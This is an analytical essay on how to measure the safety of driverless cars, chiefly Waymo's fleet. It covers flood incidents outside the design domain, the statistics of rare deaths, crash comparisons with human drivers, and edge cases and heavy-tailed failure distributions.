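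They propose defining a system as acceptably safe when a structured argument, supported by evidence, shows that it meets a set of constraints. One constraint would normally be a limit on overall risk, as it is now. Others could forbid breaking traffic law, or limit the harm to a particular group, such as emergency workers, with that limit applying even if total harm went down. They have argued elsewhere that being safer than a human driver on average is not enough. A loss would include damage to property and costs imposed on other people. They also remove the words "for a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, so that a manufacturer could not limit its argument to the conditions it had planned for.

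The alternative is to extend existing standards, and there are good reasons to do so. ISO 21448 already extended them to cover incomplete specifications without changing the meaning of safety or risk. ISO 26262 defines "unreasonable risk" in terms of what society finds morally acceptable, which could cover blocking a fire engine. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, already includes property damage as a loss, covers the vehicle's total risk, and requires developers to keep monitoring after release. Engineers also know how to work with the existing terms, whereas a list of constraints from every affected group could be long and contradictory, and some constraints would be hard to measure.

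Koopman and Widen accept that the existing definitions can be stretched further. But they object that a company whose main aim is to comply will choose whichever reading of an elastic phrase is cheapest to meet, and they argue that standards should be explicit. I find this persuasive for legal compliance and less so for measurement. An engineer who wants a failure rate needs events that two people would count the same way, and neither "unreasonable risk" nor "safety constraint" defines such events. Someone still has to define each kind of failure, such as driving into impassable water or blocking a passable lane for more than a set number of minutes, and report a rate for each.

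### Leaving the design domain

Of the proposed changes, removing the given environment affects a failure count most directly. On 20 May, a month after Waymo imposed its restrictions, another empty Waymo drove into a heavily flooded street in Atlanta and was stuck for about an hour, according to Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*. The restrictions depended partly on official warnings, and the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. If flooded streets were outside the car's design domain, was this still a failure?

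Read literally, the definition of reliability covers only the stated conditions, so a malfunction outside them does not count as a failure. This reading works for the relief controller. If a plant installs it next to a furnace at 80 °C and it stops working, the controller has not fallen short of its specification. The exclusion is fair because the plant's engineers were responsible for keeping the conditions within range. Koopman and Widen give the example of a pilot, who is supposed to avoid extreme weather. An empty taxi has no pilot, so they argue that the system itself must be responsible for staying within the stated conditions. That includes refusing to start a trip in unsuitable conditions and responding acceptably when conditions change without notice, as in their 2024 example of a sudden torrent of rain on a day with a sunny forecast.

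Under the literal reading, events outside the scope of operation would not count as failures, so an operator could also improve its record after every accident by excluding the conditions that caused it. Waymo narrowed its scope on 20 April. An identical accident on an excluded road the next day would not have affected its measured reliability.

It makes more sense, however, to count all departures from the domain but treat only those the car handles badly as failures. No design could prevent every departure, since water can rise around a car that was on a permitted road a minute earlier. If a fleet leaves its domain once in a million miles and responds acceptably 95 per cent of the time, it has one such failure per 20 million miles. Engineers can reduce this failure rate with better forecasts and maps, or by improving how the car behaves once it is in trouble.

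Forecasts and maps help only with departures that someone can predict. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a broken water main, and the company did not answer. A burst main can flood a street without any warning from a weather service, so the outcome depends on what the software does when it detects the water.

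## Measuring a rare failure rate from operating experience

The simplest way to measure how often driverless cars fail is to count a fleet's failures and divide by the miles driven. This works for scraped bumpers but not for deaths, because a fleet can drive for a long time without one, and the calculation then gives an implausible failure rate of zero.

### What a record without failures can show

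Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record is exp(−λn), the survival formula used for the relief controller with miles in place of hours. Statisticians look for the rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Driving in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles. A fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles without a death before the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its death rate falls to that level.

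The 3/n limit means that if the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. This is a weaker claim than a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 3/n, which is how people often interpret the limit.

One death during the count raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. A fleet that has its first death after 299 million miles must therefore reach about 470 million miles, with no further deaths, to bring the limit down to one death per 100 million miles. Without that death, it would have needed about 300 million.

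### How many miles driverless cars would need

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They asked three questions about their benchmark, the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The times below assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Miles | Time |
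|---|---|---|
| A death rate below the human rate, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Its own death rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate below the human rate, if the cars are really 20 per cent better | 5 billion | about 230 years |

The first figure also comes from 3/n, with a slightly higher benchmark. For the second, Kalra and Paddock use the relative uncertainty in a count of x random events, which is about 1.96/√x. To reduce this to 20 per cent, the fleet has to record 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

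The third figure is so large because 20 per cent is a small difference. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths, and cars that are 20 per cent safer would have about 43. Chance alone can move a count of 43 by ten or so, so the two would be hard to tell apart over a shorter distance. Even at 5 billion miles, the safer cars would pass the test only about half the time, because a count slightly above 43 would fail. A much safer car would need fewer miles, but never fewer than 275 million.

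Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common than deaths, so Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles without one could demonstrate an acceptable rate. They note that the required confidence varies between fields. Carmakers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components. That level would cut the 275 million miles needed for deaths to 64 million, while 99 per cent would raise it to about 420 million.

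The years in the table depend heavily on fleet size. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor accepts RAND's arithmetic but asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. Waymo says its fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 8.8 billion would take around 42 years.

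RAND asked whether developers could prove their cars safe before releasing them. Waymo instead gathers most of its evidence while running a taxi service, so passengers and other road users are exposed to the risk while Waymo measures it.

The problem is older than driverless cars. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, drew attention to it in critical software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) summarises the main conclusion that some systems need such high reliability that failure-free testing alone would take an infeasible amount of time to establish it. Demonstrating aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Human drivers at 25 mph have about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, some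 270 times the aviation target, and this higher rate is the only reason a road fleet might be able to collect enough miles.

A failure-free record is also a poor basis for predicting reliability over longer periods. If all failure rates were considered equally likely at the start, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

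### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

The 3/n rule uses only the car's road-test results. Developers also put a car through design reviews, track tests and simulations before it drives on public roads, and it seems wasteful to ignore that evidence. Bayesian inference is the standard way to include it. An assessor first uses the earlier evidence to set out how plausible each possible failure rate is, called a prior distribution, and then revises that distribution using the road-test results.

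A prior has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and no engineer knows enough to do that, so people pick a convenient curve. The choice would hardly matter with thousands of failures, because the data would outweigh the curve. But Zhao and colleagues point out that when there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the curve that nobody can justify.

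Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses only assumptions an assessor can defend. In their main example, these are a goal, ε, a probability, θ, that the car already meets the goal, and a limit on how safe any car could be. Suppose the company aims to be 100 times safer than human drivers, so that ε is 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that it has met this goal. Infinitely many priors fit these assumptions. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the car's safety after the test, so that no hidden assumption can make the car look better.

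If nobody has died, the worst prior has only two points. It places the favourable 90 per cent exactly at the goal, because that is the worst rate at which the company has still succeeded. It places the other 10 per cent just above the human death rate, p. A car that was far more dangerous would soon reveal itself by killing someone, whereas a car slightly worse than a human driver can go a long way without doing so. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human is then

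θ exp(−εn) / [θ exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) exp(−pn)].

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for n gives the mileage.

| Confidence beforehand that the car meets its goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |

Zhao and colleagues report the first and last rows. The middle row follows from the formula and is very close to RAND's 275 million miles. In this example, the RAND figure therefore suits an assessor who thinks there is a 50% chance that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver.

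When the distance is reduced from 275 to 69 million miles, most of the assessor's final confidence in the car comes from what they believed before it was driven. They began with odds of 9 to 1 that the car was good. A car just worse than a human driver would get through 69 million miles without a death 47 per cent of the time, so the clean record roughly doubles the odds, to 19 to 1.

The result therefore depends on whether the 90 per cent can be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup system, without learned components, that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The assessor would look at how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This is reasonable for a nuclear shutdown system, where the method originated. It is much harder for a driverless car, because the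 backup has to detect when to stop, and a simple monitor might also have missed the danger in San Antonio. Driverless cars also lack a long history of verified systems from which to estimate the percentage.

Under conservative inference with the same 90 per cent prior, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, by the formula that Zhao and colleagues give for tests with failures. The 3/n approach would require about 435 million. The conservative figure is higher because, in the worst-case prior after a death, a good car is almost perfect, with a death rate at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against that possibility. Conservative inference also cannot support any claim better than the engineering goal, however long the clean record, because the assessor offered no evidence about rates below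 it.

### When the failure rate depends on the road

All these calculations assume a single failure rate, but a car's rate changes with its operational profile. To account for this, Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, divides the operational design domain into separate operating conditions. The overall rate is a weighted sum over these conditions, like Dong and colleagues' sum over cells, but each condition is large enough for a person to name, such as city driving in the rain.

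A hypothetical fleet crashes once per million miles on dry roads and ten times per million in heavy rain. If 5 per cent of its miles are in heavy rain and the rest are on dry roads, it averages 1.45 crashes per million miles. A car in the fleet that works in a wet city and drives 40 per cent of its miles in heavy rain would average 4.6. Using the fleet's average for this car would underestimate its risk by a factor of about three.

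The car's crash rate cannot be estimated from its own crashes, because only 0.046 would be expected in 10,000 miles. That distance is enough, however, to establish that it drives in the rain 40 per cent of the time. Popov therefore uses the car's records to update the mix of conditions and the whole fleet's records to update the failure rate in each condition, with a separate prior for each part. If the fleet has driven 100 million miles, including 5 million in heavy rain that produced about 50 crashes, the wet rate can be estimated to within about 30 per cent.

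Popov suggests that a manufacturer could use this to recall or warn only the cars operating in conditions where the safety claim does not hold. Waymo's flood recall covered the whole fleet, but its restrictions by place and weather were close to what Popov suggests.

So far the method has worked only on invented examples. Popov looked for real data in the crash databases of the United States, Britain and Germany, but none had enough detail. The method also needs a list of conditions drawn up in advance, and it provides little information about conditions in which the fleet has hardly driven. Popov sets aside the possibility that a car fails to detect that it has left its design domain, which is why floods are so difficult.

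### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driverless miles. It cited 170 million in spring 2026, and its safety data showed a total of 271.3 million by the end of June. The miles were driven in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

The company counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require. For human drivers, it divides the number of crashed vehicles in police records by the miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Crashes count regardless of fault.

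| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 per cent | 85 to 99 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 per cent | 77 to 85 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 per cent | 79 to 85 |

The approximate counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They treat the human figure as exact and reflect only random variation in Waymo's own count.

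The overall figure for injuries averages over large differences between types of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48 per cent, and these make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

Small counts can produce large percentages. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for both Atlanta and Los Angeles. When Atlanta first appeared in the data, human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance, according to a Waymo statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have a 30 per cent chance of recording none. In Los Angeles the expected number is about ten, and the same fleet would have roughly one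 chance in 20,000 of recording none.

Waymo's researchers produced most of this evidence. The newest peer-reviewed study listed on its safety page, a company publication by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. The larger totals use the same methods, but Waymo publishes them on its website before journal review.

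One substantial outside check now comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, which studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reports 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The institute has some connection to Waymo, which quotes its chief research officer under the heading "research partners", but IIHS researchers sorted the crashes themselves.

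Autonomous-vehicle companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read 736 reports from several companies and judged that only 22 per cent described something a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. Allowing for chance variation in that count, the estimated reduction in crashes relative to human drivers is between 60 and 76 per cent. If the researchers had counted twice as many crashes, the reduction would have been only 37 per cent, so their judgement could matter more than chance. The results also differed between cities, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

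No comparable figure exists for other driverless fleets because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily.

### Injuries are not deaths

The evidence on injuries is strong. Two groups using different methods both found a reduction of about 80 per cent, and the difference between the 183 crashes observed and the 1,024 expected is too large to be due to chance.

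Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because its cars have not driven far enough in the areas where it operates for a statistically significant comparison. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reported that this was still true in September. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even a record with no deaths would give an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million, which is no lower than the national rate. One death would raise the limit to 1.7, and two would raise it to 2.3. The national rate is also a poor match for this fleet, since it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles.

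Waymo has good reason to combine deaths with serious injuries. A technology that caused few serious injuries but many deaths would look safe if only serious injuries were counted. However, the three crashes in the combined category cannot show how many deaths to expect. A 95 per cent fall in the combined figure makes a fall in deaths likely but does not establish its size, so it would be wrong to quote 95 per cent as the reduction in deaths.

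### New software and new places

Like any failure rate, RAND's mileages apply only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. Strigini (2025) notes this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* while defending the study's conclusion. Waymo's total, however, combines every version of its software and hardware since driverless service began.

Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and that researchers studying automatic braking routinely combine several manufacturers' systems. It adds that recent driving makes up a large part of the total because the fleet has grown quickly. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals gives 50.7 million miles in a single quarter, with around 25 injury crashes, or 0.5 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to March. The total number of serious crashes stayed at three, although human drivers would have had about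 eight more over the quarter's miles. Pooling the versions therefore does not seem to have obscured a recent decline in safety. However, the newest serious crashes are the most likely to be missing from the count, because Waymo marks a crash as unknown in this category if it has not yet obtained the police report.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a new version must drive, given the old version's record. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim described earlier. If the assessor is certain that the update is no worse, the new version needs no miles. At 99 per cent certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. After the update, the assessor has no direct evidence that the new version meets its safety goal, only a belief that it is at least as good as the old one.

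Past a certain point, extra miles on the old version can even increase the requirement, because an extremely long clean record suggests the old version was nearly perfect, and the new version could easily be worse.

A growing fleet makes injury rates easier to measure. At 4 million miles a week, a software version that stays in service for a month covers about 17 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have three or four serious crashes. If the version had none, that would be just enough to show that it was safer than human drivers on this measure. Showing the same for deaths would require keeping the version in service for 16 months.

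The places where the cars operate change, as does their software. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. None of the five areas has much snow. Waymo also operates in San Antonio, which is not one of the five, but the April flood there would not have added to the injury count even if the city had been included.

Some evidence suggests that the injury rate carries over from one city to another. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate of ordinary crashes would therefore probably be similar in a sixth city with similar weather and roads. These figures don't predict how the fleet would perform in snow or in the many rare situations it has not yet encountered.

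### Which human driver?

A comparison between a driverless fleet and human drivers needs to use the same units. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. If it were compared with the 1.9 figure, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would appear nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

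Waymo raises the human injury rate in its benchmark because federal researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, its 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 74 per cent. The company makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. However, counting two serious Waymo crashes with missing police reports would reduce the 95 per cent figure to 91 per cent.

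Time of day is harder to correct for. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage figures are annual averages, so nobody can match them to the hours when a taxi fleet drives.

Some critics object to using the average driver as a standard because the average includes drunk and distracted people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that comparing Waymo's cars with these drivers mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo answers that it is measuring the effect of its cars on the roads as they are now. That is the right standard for deciding whether a city is better off with the taxis, but a sober person with a new car may want to know whether the taxi is safer than driving themselves.

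In a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury insurance claims over 25 million miles than human-driven vehicles in general. The reduction was 90 per cent against human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age accounts for very little of the gap. The study did not separate sober drivers from drunk ones, and it was still under peer review when Waymo described it.

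Critics also object that robotaxis often drive empty, with no occupants to injure. Waymo accepts that this lowers its injury figures. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82 per cent.

### Disengagements and minor crashes as a guide to severe ones

Since deaths are too rare to count, one alternative is to count a more frequent event and assume that deaths rise and fall with it. During supervised testing, that event is usually the disengagement, when control passes from the software to the human driver. Disengagements are common enough to show a trend within months. Zhao and colleagues fitted standard models of software improvement to this trend and found them useful for planning a test programme, but they argue against basing safety decisions on the result.

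The disengagement rate can fall without any reduction in crash risk. Suppose a test fleet has 1,000 disengagements in a year, ten of which would have ended in a crash if the driver had not stepped in. The developer fixes a fault that made the car hesitate at car-park exits, which removes 900 harmless disengagements. The rate falls by 90 per cent, but the risk of a crash is unchanged. Drivers also learn to trust the car and wait longer before taking over, so the rate can fall even when nobody has fixed anything. The measure is also unavailable once the car operates without a driver, which is when the public starts to need it.

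Minor crashes involve actual collisions, but their count is a weak guide to the rate of serious ones. In 41 per cent of the crashes that Waymo reports to the federal government, the vehicles' speed changed by less than 1 mph. The number of reports also depends on the reporting rules. These changed in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), and IIHS says that the property-damage threshold is now closer to the one for human drivers. A fall in reported minor crashes after that date may be partly due to the rule change.

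Waymo's own figures can be used to test whether the number of injury crashes predicts the number of serious-injury crashes. Human drivers in the benchmark have about 18 injury crashes for each serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about ten serious ones, but it has had three, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Predicting serious crashes from injury crashes would therefore have overstated the danger of Waymo's cars, which is safer than understating it. But the same method would understate the danger of a fleet that avoided most small collisions and occasionally drove into deep water at speed. A larger share of that fleet's injury crashes would be serious, and its injury rate would stay low until a car carrying passengers drove into the water.

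## Rare situations that testing has not met

Deep water is only one of the rare situations that a driverless car may handle badly. Thousands of them could together matter a great deal, even if each causes trouble only once in billions of miles. A developer who finds and fixes them one at a time may never fix more than a small share.

### What an edge case is

People in the industry call these situations edge cases, often meaning only that they are unusual. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the system's training data lacks or under-represents, however common it is on the road. High-visibility vests are common, but they are an edge case for a car whose developer kept it away from construction zones during training. Koopman's team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow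 clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

The definition should also account for testing, because if testers have tried a situation many times, the developer at least knows how the car behaves there, even if training covered it poorly.

An edge case can be a rare object, such as a stop sign requiring drivers to give way to crossing fighter jets, which Koopman has seen at naval air stations. It can be a rare event, such as an oil spill that makes a dry road slippery. It can also be a rare combination of ordinary things, such as Koopman's example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is a pedestrian resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker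 turns the sign to "slow".

Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs. When a person is next to a stop sign, the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed or a road worker is holding it. Other clues are unreliable, because either a worker or a pedestrian may be wearing a bright vest, and the construction zone may be out of sight around a corner.

A developer can search its data for jets or oil spills, but it can't easily search for a combination that nobody has thought of. A hundred familiar things can form 161,700 sets of three. Most of these sets need no special response, but nobody has checked them all.

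Koopman also holds that whenever a car without an equipment defect makes a mistake, it has by definition met an edge case. This definition is awkward for measurement because it counts ordinary programming errors as edge cases, and some edge cases would be discovered only after an accident. Counting examples in the training and test data is more useful because an engineer can do it beforehand.

### Ten situations or ten thousand

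Suppose two driving systems each fail once per million miles. System A fails in ten situations, each of which causes a failure once per 10 million miles. System B fails in ten thousand situations, each of which causes a failure once per 10 billion miles. Suppose also that after each failure, the developer permanently fixes how the system handles the situation that caused it.

Let λᵢ be the failure rate from situation i. The chance that this situation has caused no failure in N miles is exp(−λᵢN), the same survival formula as before. If it has caused none, nobody has fixed it, and it still adds λᵢ to the total. The expected remaining failure rate is therefore

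Σ λᵢ exp(−λᵢN).

After 100 million miles, each situation in system A has come up ten times on average, so the chance that any particular one has never come up, and therefore remains unfixed, is exp(−10), or about 0.005 per cent. Each situation in system B has come up only 0.01 times on average, so the same chance is exp(−0.01), or about 99 per cent. By then system B's developer has fixed about a hundred situations, ten times as many as system A's developer, but system B still fails once every 1.01 million miles.

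System B has a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare situations together account for a large share of the risk. Real systems probably have some common problems as well, so the table includes system C, in which ten situations cause half the failures and ten thousand others cause the rest.

| Miles driven | System A: share of failure rate left | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 37% | 99.9% | 80% |
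| 100 million | 0.005% | 99% | 50% |
| 1 billion | about 0 | 90% | 48% |
| 10 billion | about 0 | 37% | 30% |

System C's early progress would be the most misleading. Its failure rate halves over the first 100 million miles, so a manager who extended that trend would expect it to halve again soon, but the next 900 million miles remove only another two or three percentage points. System B would take about 33 years to halve its failure rate at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo's fleet drives.

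### The argument that testing hits a ceiling

The comparison between systems A and B is a smaller version of one in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. Koopman imagined a billion miles of testing and either 100 or 100,000 kinds of unsafe "surprise", and used the example to argue that a developer cannot make a car safe enough just by driving it, waiting for failures and fixing them.

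The argument assumes that the road has a heavy tail. Koopman treated this as a hypothesis and put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. One reason to believe it is the number of ways subsystems can combine. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on projects whose value depends on rare cases, describes how a self-driving project is left, after the easy repairs, with failures that arise when half a dozen subsystems interact. A car with 100 subsystems has about 1.2 billion sets of six. If even one in 100,000 of those sets could cause a failure, there would be some 12,000 situations to fix, more than system B has.

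Koopman also assumes that any affordable test programme will encounter at most a small part of the tail. This follows from the arithmetic if the tail is as long as system B's. He objects to replacing road mileage with closed tracks and simulators because they test only what someone has already thought of.

The next premise is that each fix removes only the situation that prompted it. His calculation also assumes that every fix works and does no harm elsewhere. This strongly favors the developer in system B, where the hundred fixes in the first 100 million miles lower the failure rate by a total of one failure per 100 million miles. A single new fault that causes failures at that rate would cancel all of them.

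If all this is right, the failure rate stops improving long before the car is safe enough. Koopman is more cautious in the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) than in his slides. He writes that a heavy tail "could" defeat a "simplistic drive/fail/fix" process, and concludes that cars must be able to detect when something is new to them and stay safe anyway. While driving, Koopman once saw a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. He could respond safely without recognising the situation. He warns that machine learning tends to be over-confident in unfamiliar situations, so a car may not slow down or call a remote assistant when it should.

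The essay *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* takes the opposite view and favours faster deployment. It argues that robocars become safer because the software team corrects every mistake they make, and that taking risks on public roads is often the only way to find the problems. This describes system A well, but in system B the team could correct every mistake for years with almost no effect on safety.

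### How much one fix covers

The most disputed premise is that a fix covers only one situation. A learned system does not store a separate rule for each scene, so if engineers add examples of one overturned lorry to its training data, it may also get better at handling overturned vans, fallen trees and spilled furniture. This wider improvement could have a very large effect on system B.

| Situations covered by each fix | Share of system B's failure rate left after 100 million miles |
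|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% |

If each fix covers a thousand situations, system B behaves exactly like system A. The length of the tail therefore depends on how many situations the system learns to handle from each fix, as well as on which situations occur on the road.

Koopman partly agrees, writing in his abstract that it will help to generalise from road data to whole classes of unusual situations. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) adds that a rare case is not necessarily difficult, even if it never came up during development. Waymo's similar injury rates in different cities support the idea that systems can generalise in ordinary driving, but they are weak evidence about rare situations.

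There is also evidence that learned systems can fail to generalise over small differences. Koopman's 2018 slides show a detector that missed a real cyclist, and list failures to detect someone in front of a dark vehicle or beside a light pole. Each case involved a familiar object in an unhelpful setting. These detectors are several generations old and newer ones have surely improved, but the two stop signs suggest why the problem might persist. A car can steer round a sofa on the freeway without identifying it, because the safe response to almost any large object is the same. The two stop signs look nearly alike but need different responses, so training that makes the car wait for workers could also make it wait for pedestrians who are only leaning on a pole.

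Koopman thinks catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it can be done at all. He bases this partly on robotaxi news, which is a poor sample because reporters do not cover the scenes a car handles well. Judging by its injury rate, Waymo has already caught enough edge cases, but nobody knows how much risk of severe harm rare situations still pose.

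### Estimating what nobody has seen

There is a way to estimate the size of the tail from the failures a fleet has already had. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on wartime code-breaking work with Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is that

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of observations so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

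This works because an observation whose kind appears nowhere else in the record would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. Exactly f₁ of the n observations meet this condition. The estimate strictly applies to a record with one observation fewer, so it is slightly biased, but the bias falls as 1/n, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017).

The estimate would distinguish system A from system B. Suppose each fleet drives 100 million miles and has about 100 failures, and nobody fixes anything. System A's ten situations appear about ten times each. Almost certainly none appears just once, which makes the estimate zero. In system B about 99 situations appear once, which makes the estimate 99 per cent. This matches the share of the failure rate that would remain after fixing every situation seen so far. The match is exact on average because a situation with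 rate λ appears once in N miles with probability λN exp(−λN), so the expected number of such situations, divided by N, is Σ λᵢ exp(−λᵢN), which is also the expected failure rate after those fixes.

If a developer fixes situations along the way and every fix works, no failure ever repeats, and f₁/n is 100 per cent for both systems. The engineers must therefore count how often each situation arises, including the times when the new software handles it well. Alternatively, they can track how often new kinds appear per mile. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on measuring driverless cars, recommends this and counts only situations the designers did not think of, leaving out ordinary bugs. It also stresses the need to look for surprises by investigating near misses and odd but harmless behaviour. A team that investigates only crashes will find few surprises, even if there are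 many.

The estimate's main weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as a kind. Suppose three engineers each sort the same log of 200 events in which a fleet's cars behaved badly.

| Example of a kind | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next event is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 8 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Closed freeway lane | 60 | 30 | 15% |
| Closed freeway lane at night, with cones but no sign | 150 | 120 | 60% |

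The car and its log are the same in every row. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect in real data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 1,533 short recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 kinds by adding the sensor's tilt, then 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The share of the data in thinly covered kinds rose each time, although they had added no recordings. Their measure counts kinds with fewer examples than a chosen threshold, as well as kinds with none.

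Pal and colleagues also report that about 95 per cent of the data fell into categories with fewer than five examples, both for finely divided movement recordings and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They see the similar figures as a sign that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning in use. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because they chose how finely to divide each dataset, and shorter diagnosis codes would have given a lower figure.

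For reliability, it is most useful to group failures by what a fix covers, so that a failure counts as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) allow this definition in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They tried their approach on about 5,000 recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote software for real users, but instead grouped failures by the similarity of their descriptions, which gave 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure began at around 15 per cent, and it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that it had fallen below 10 per cent.

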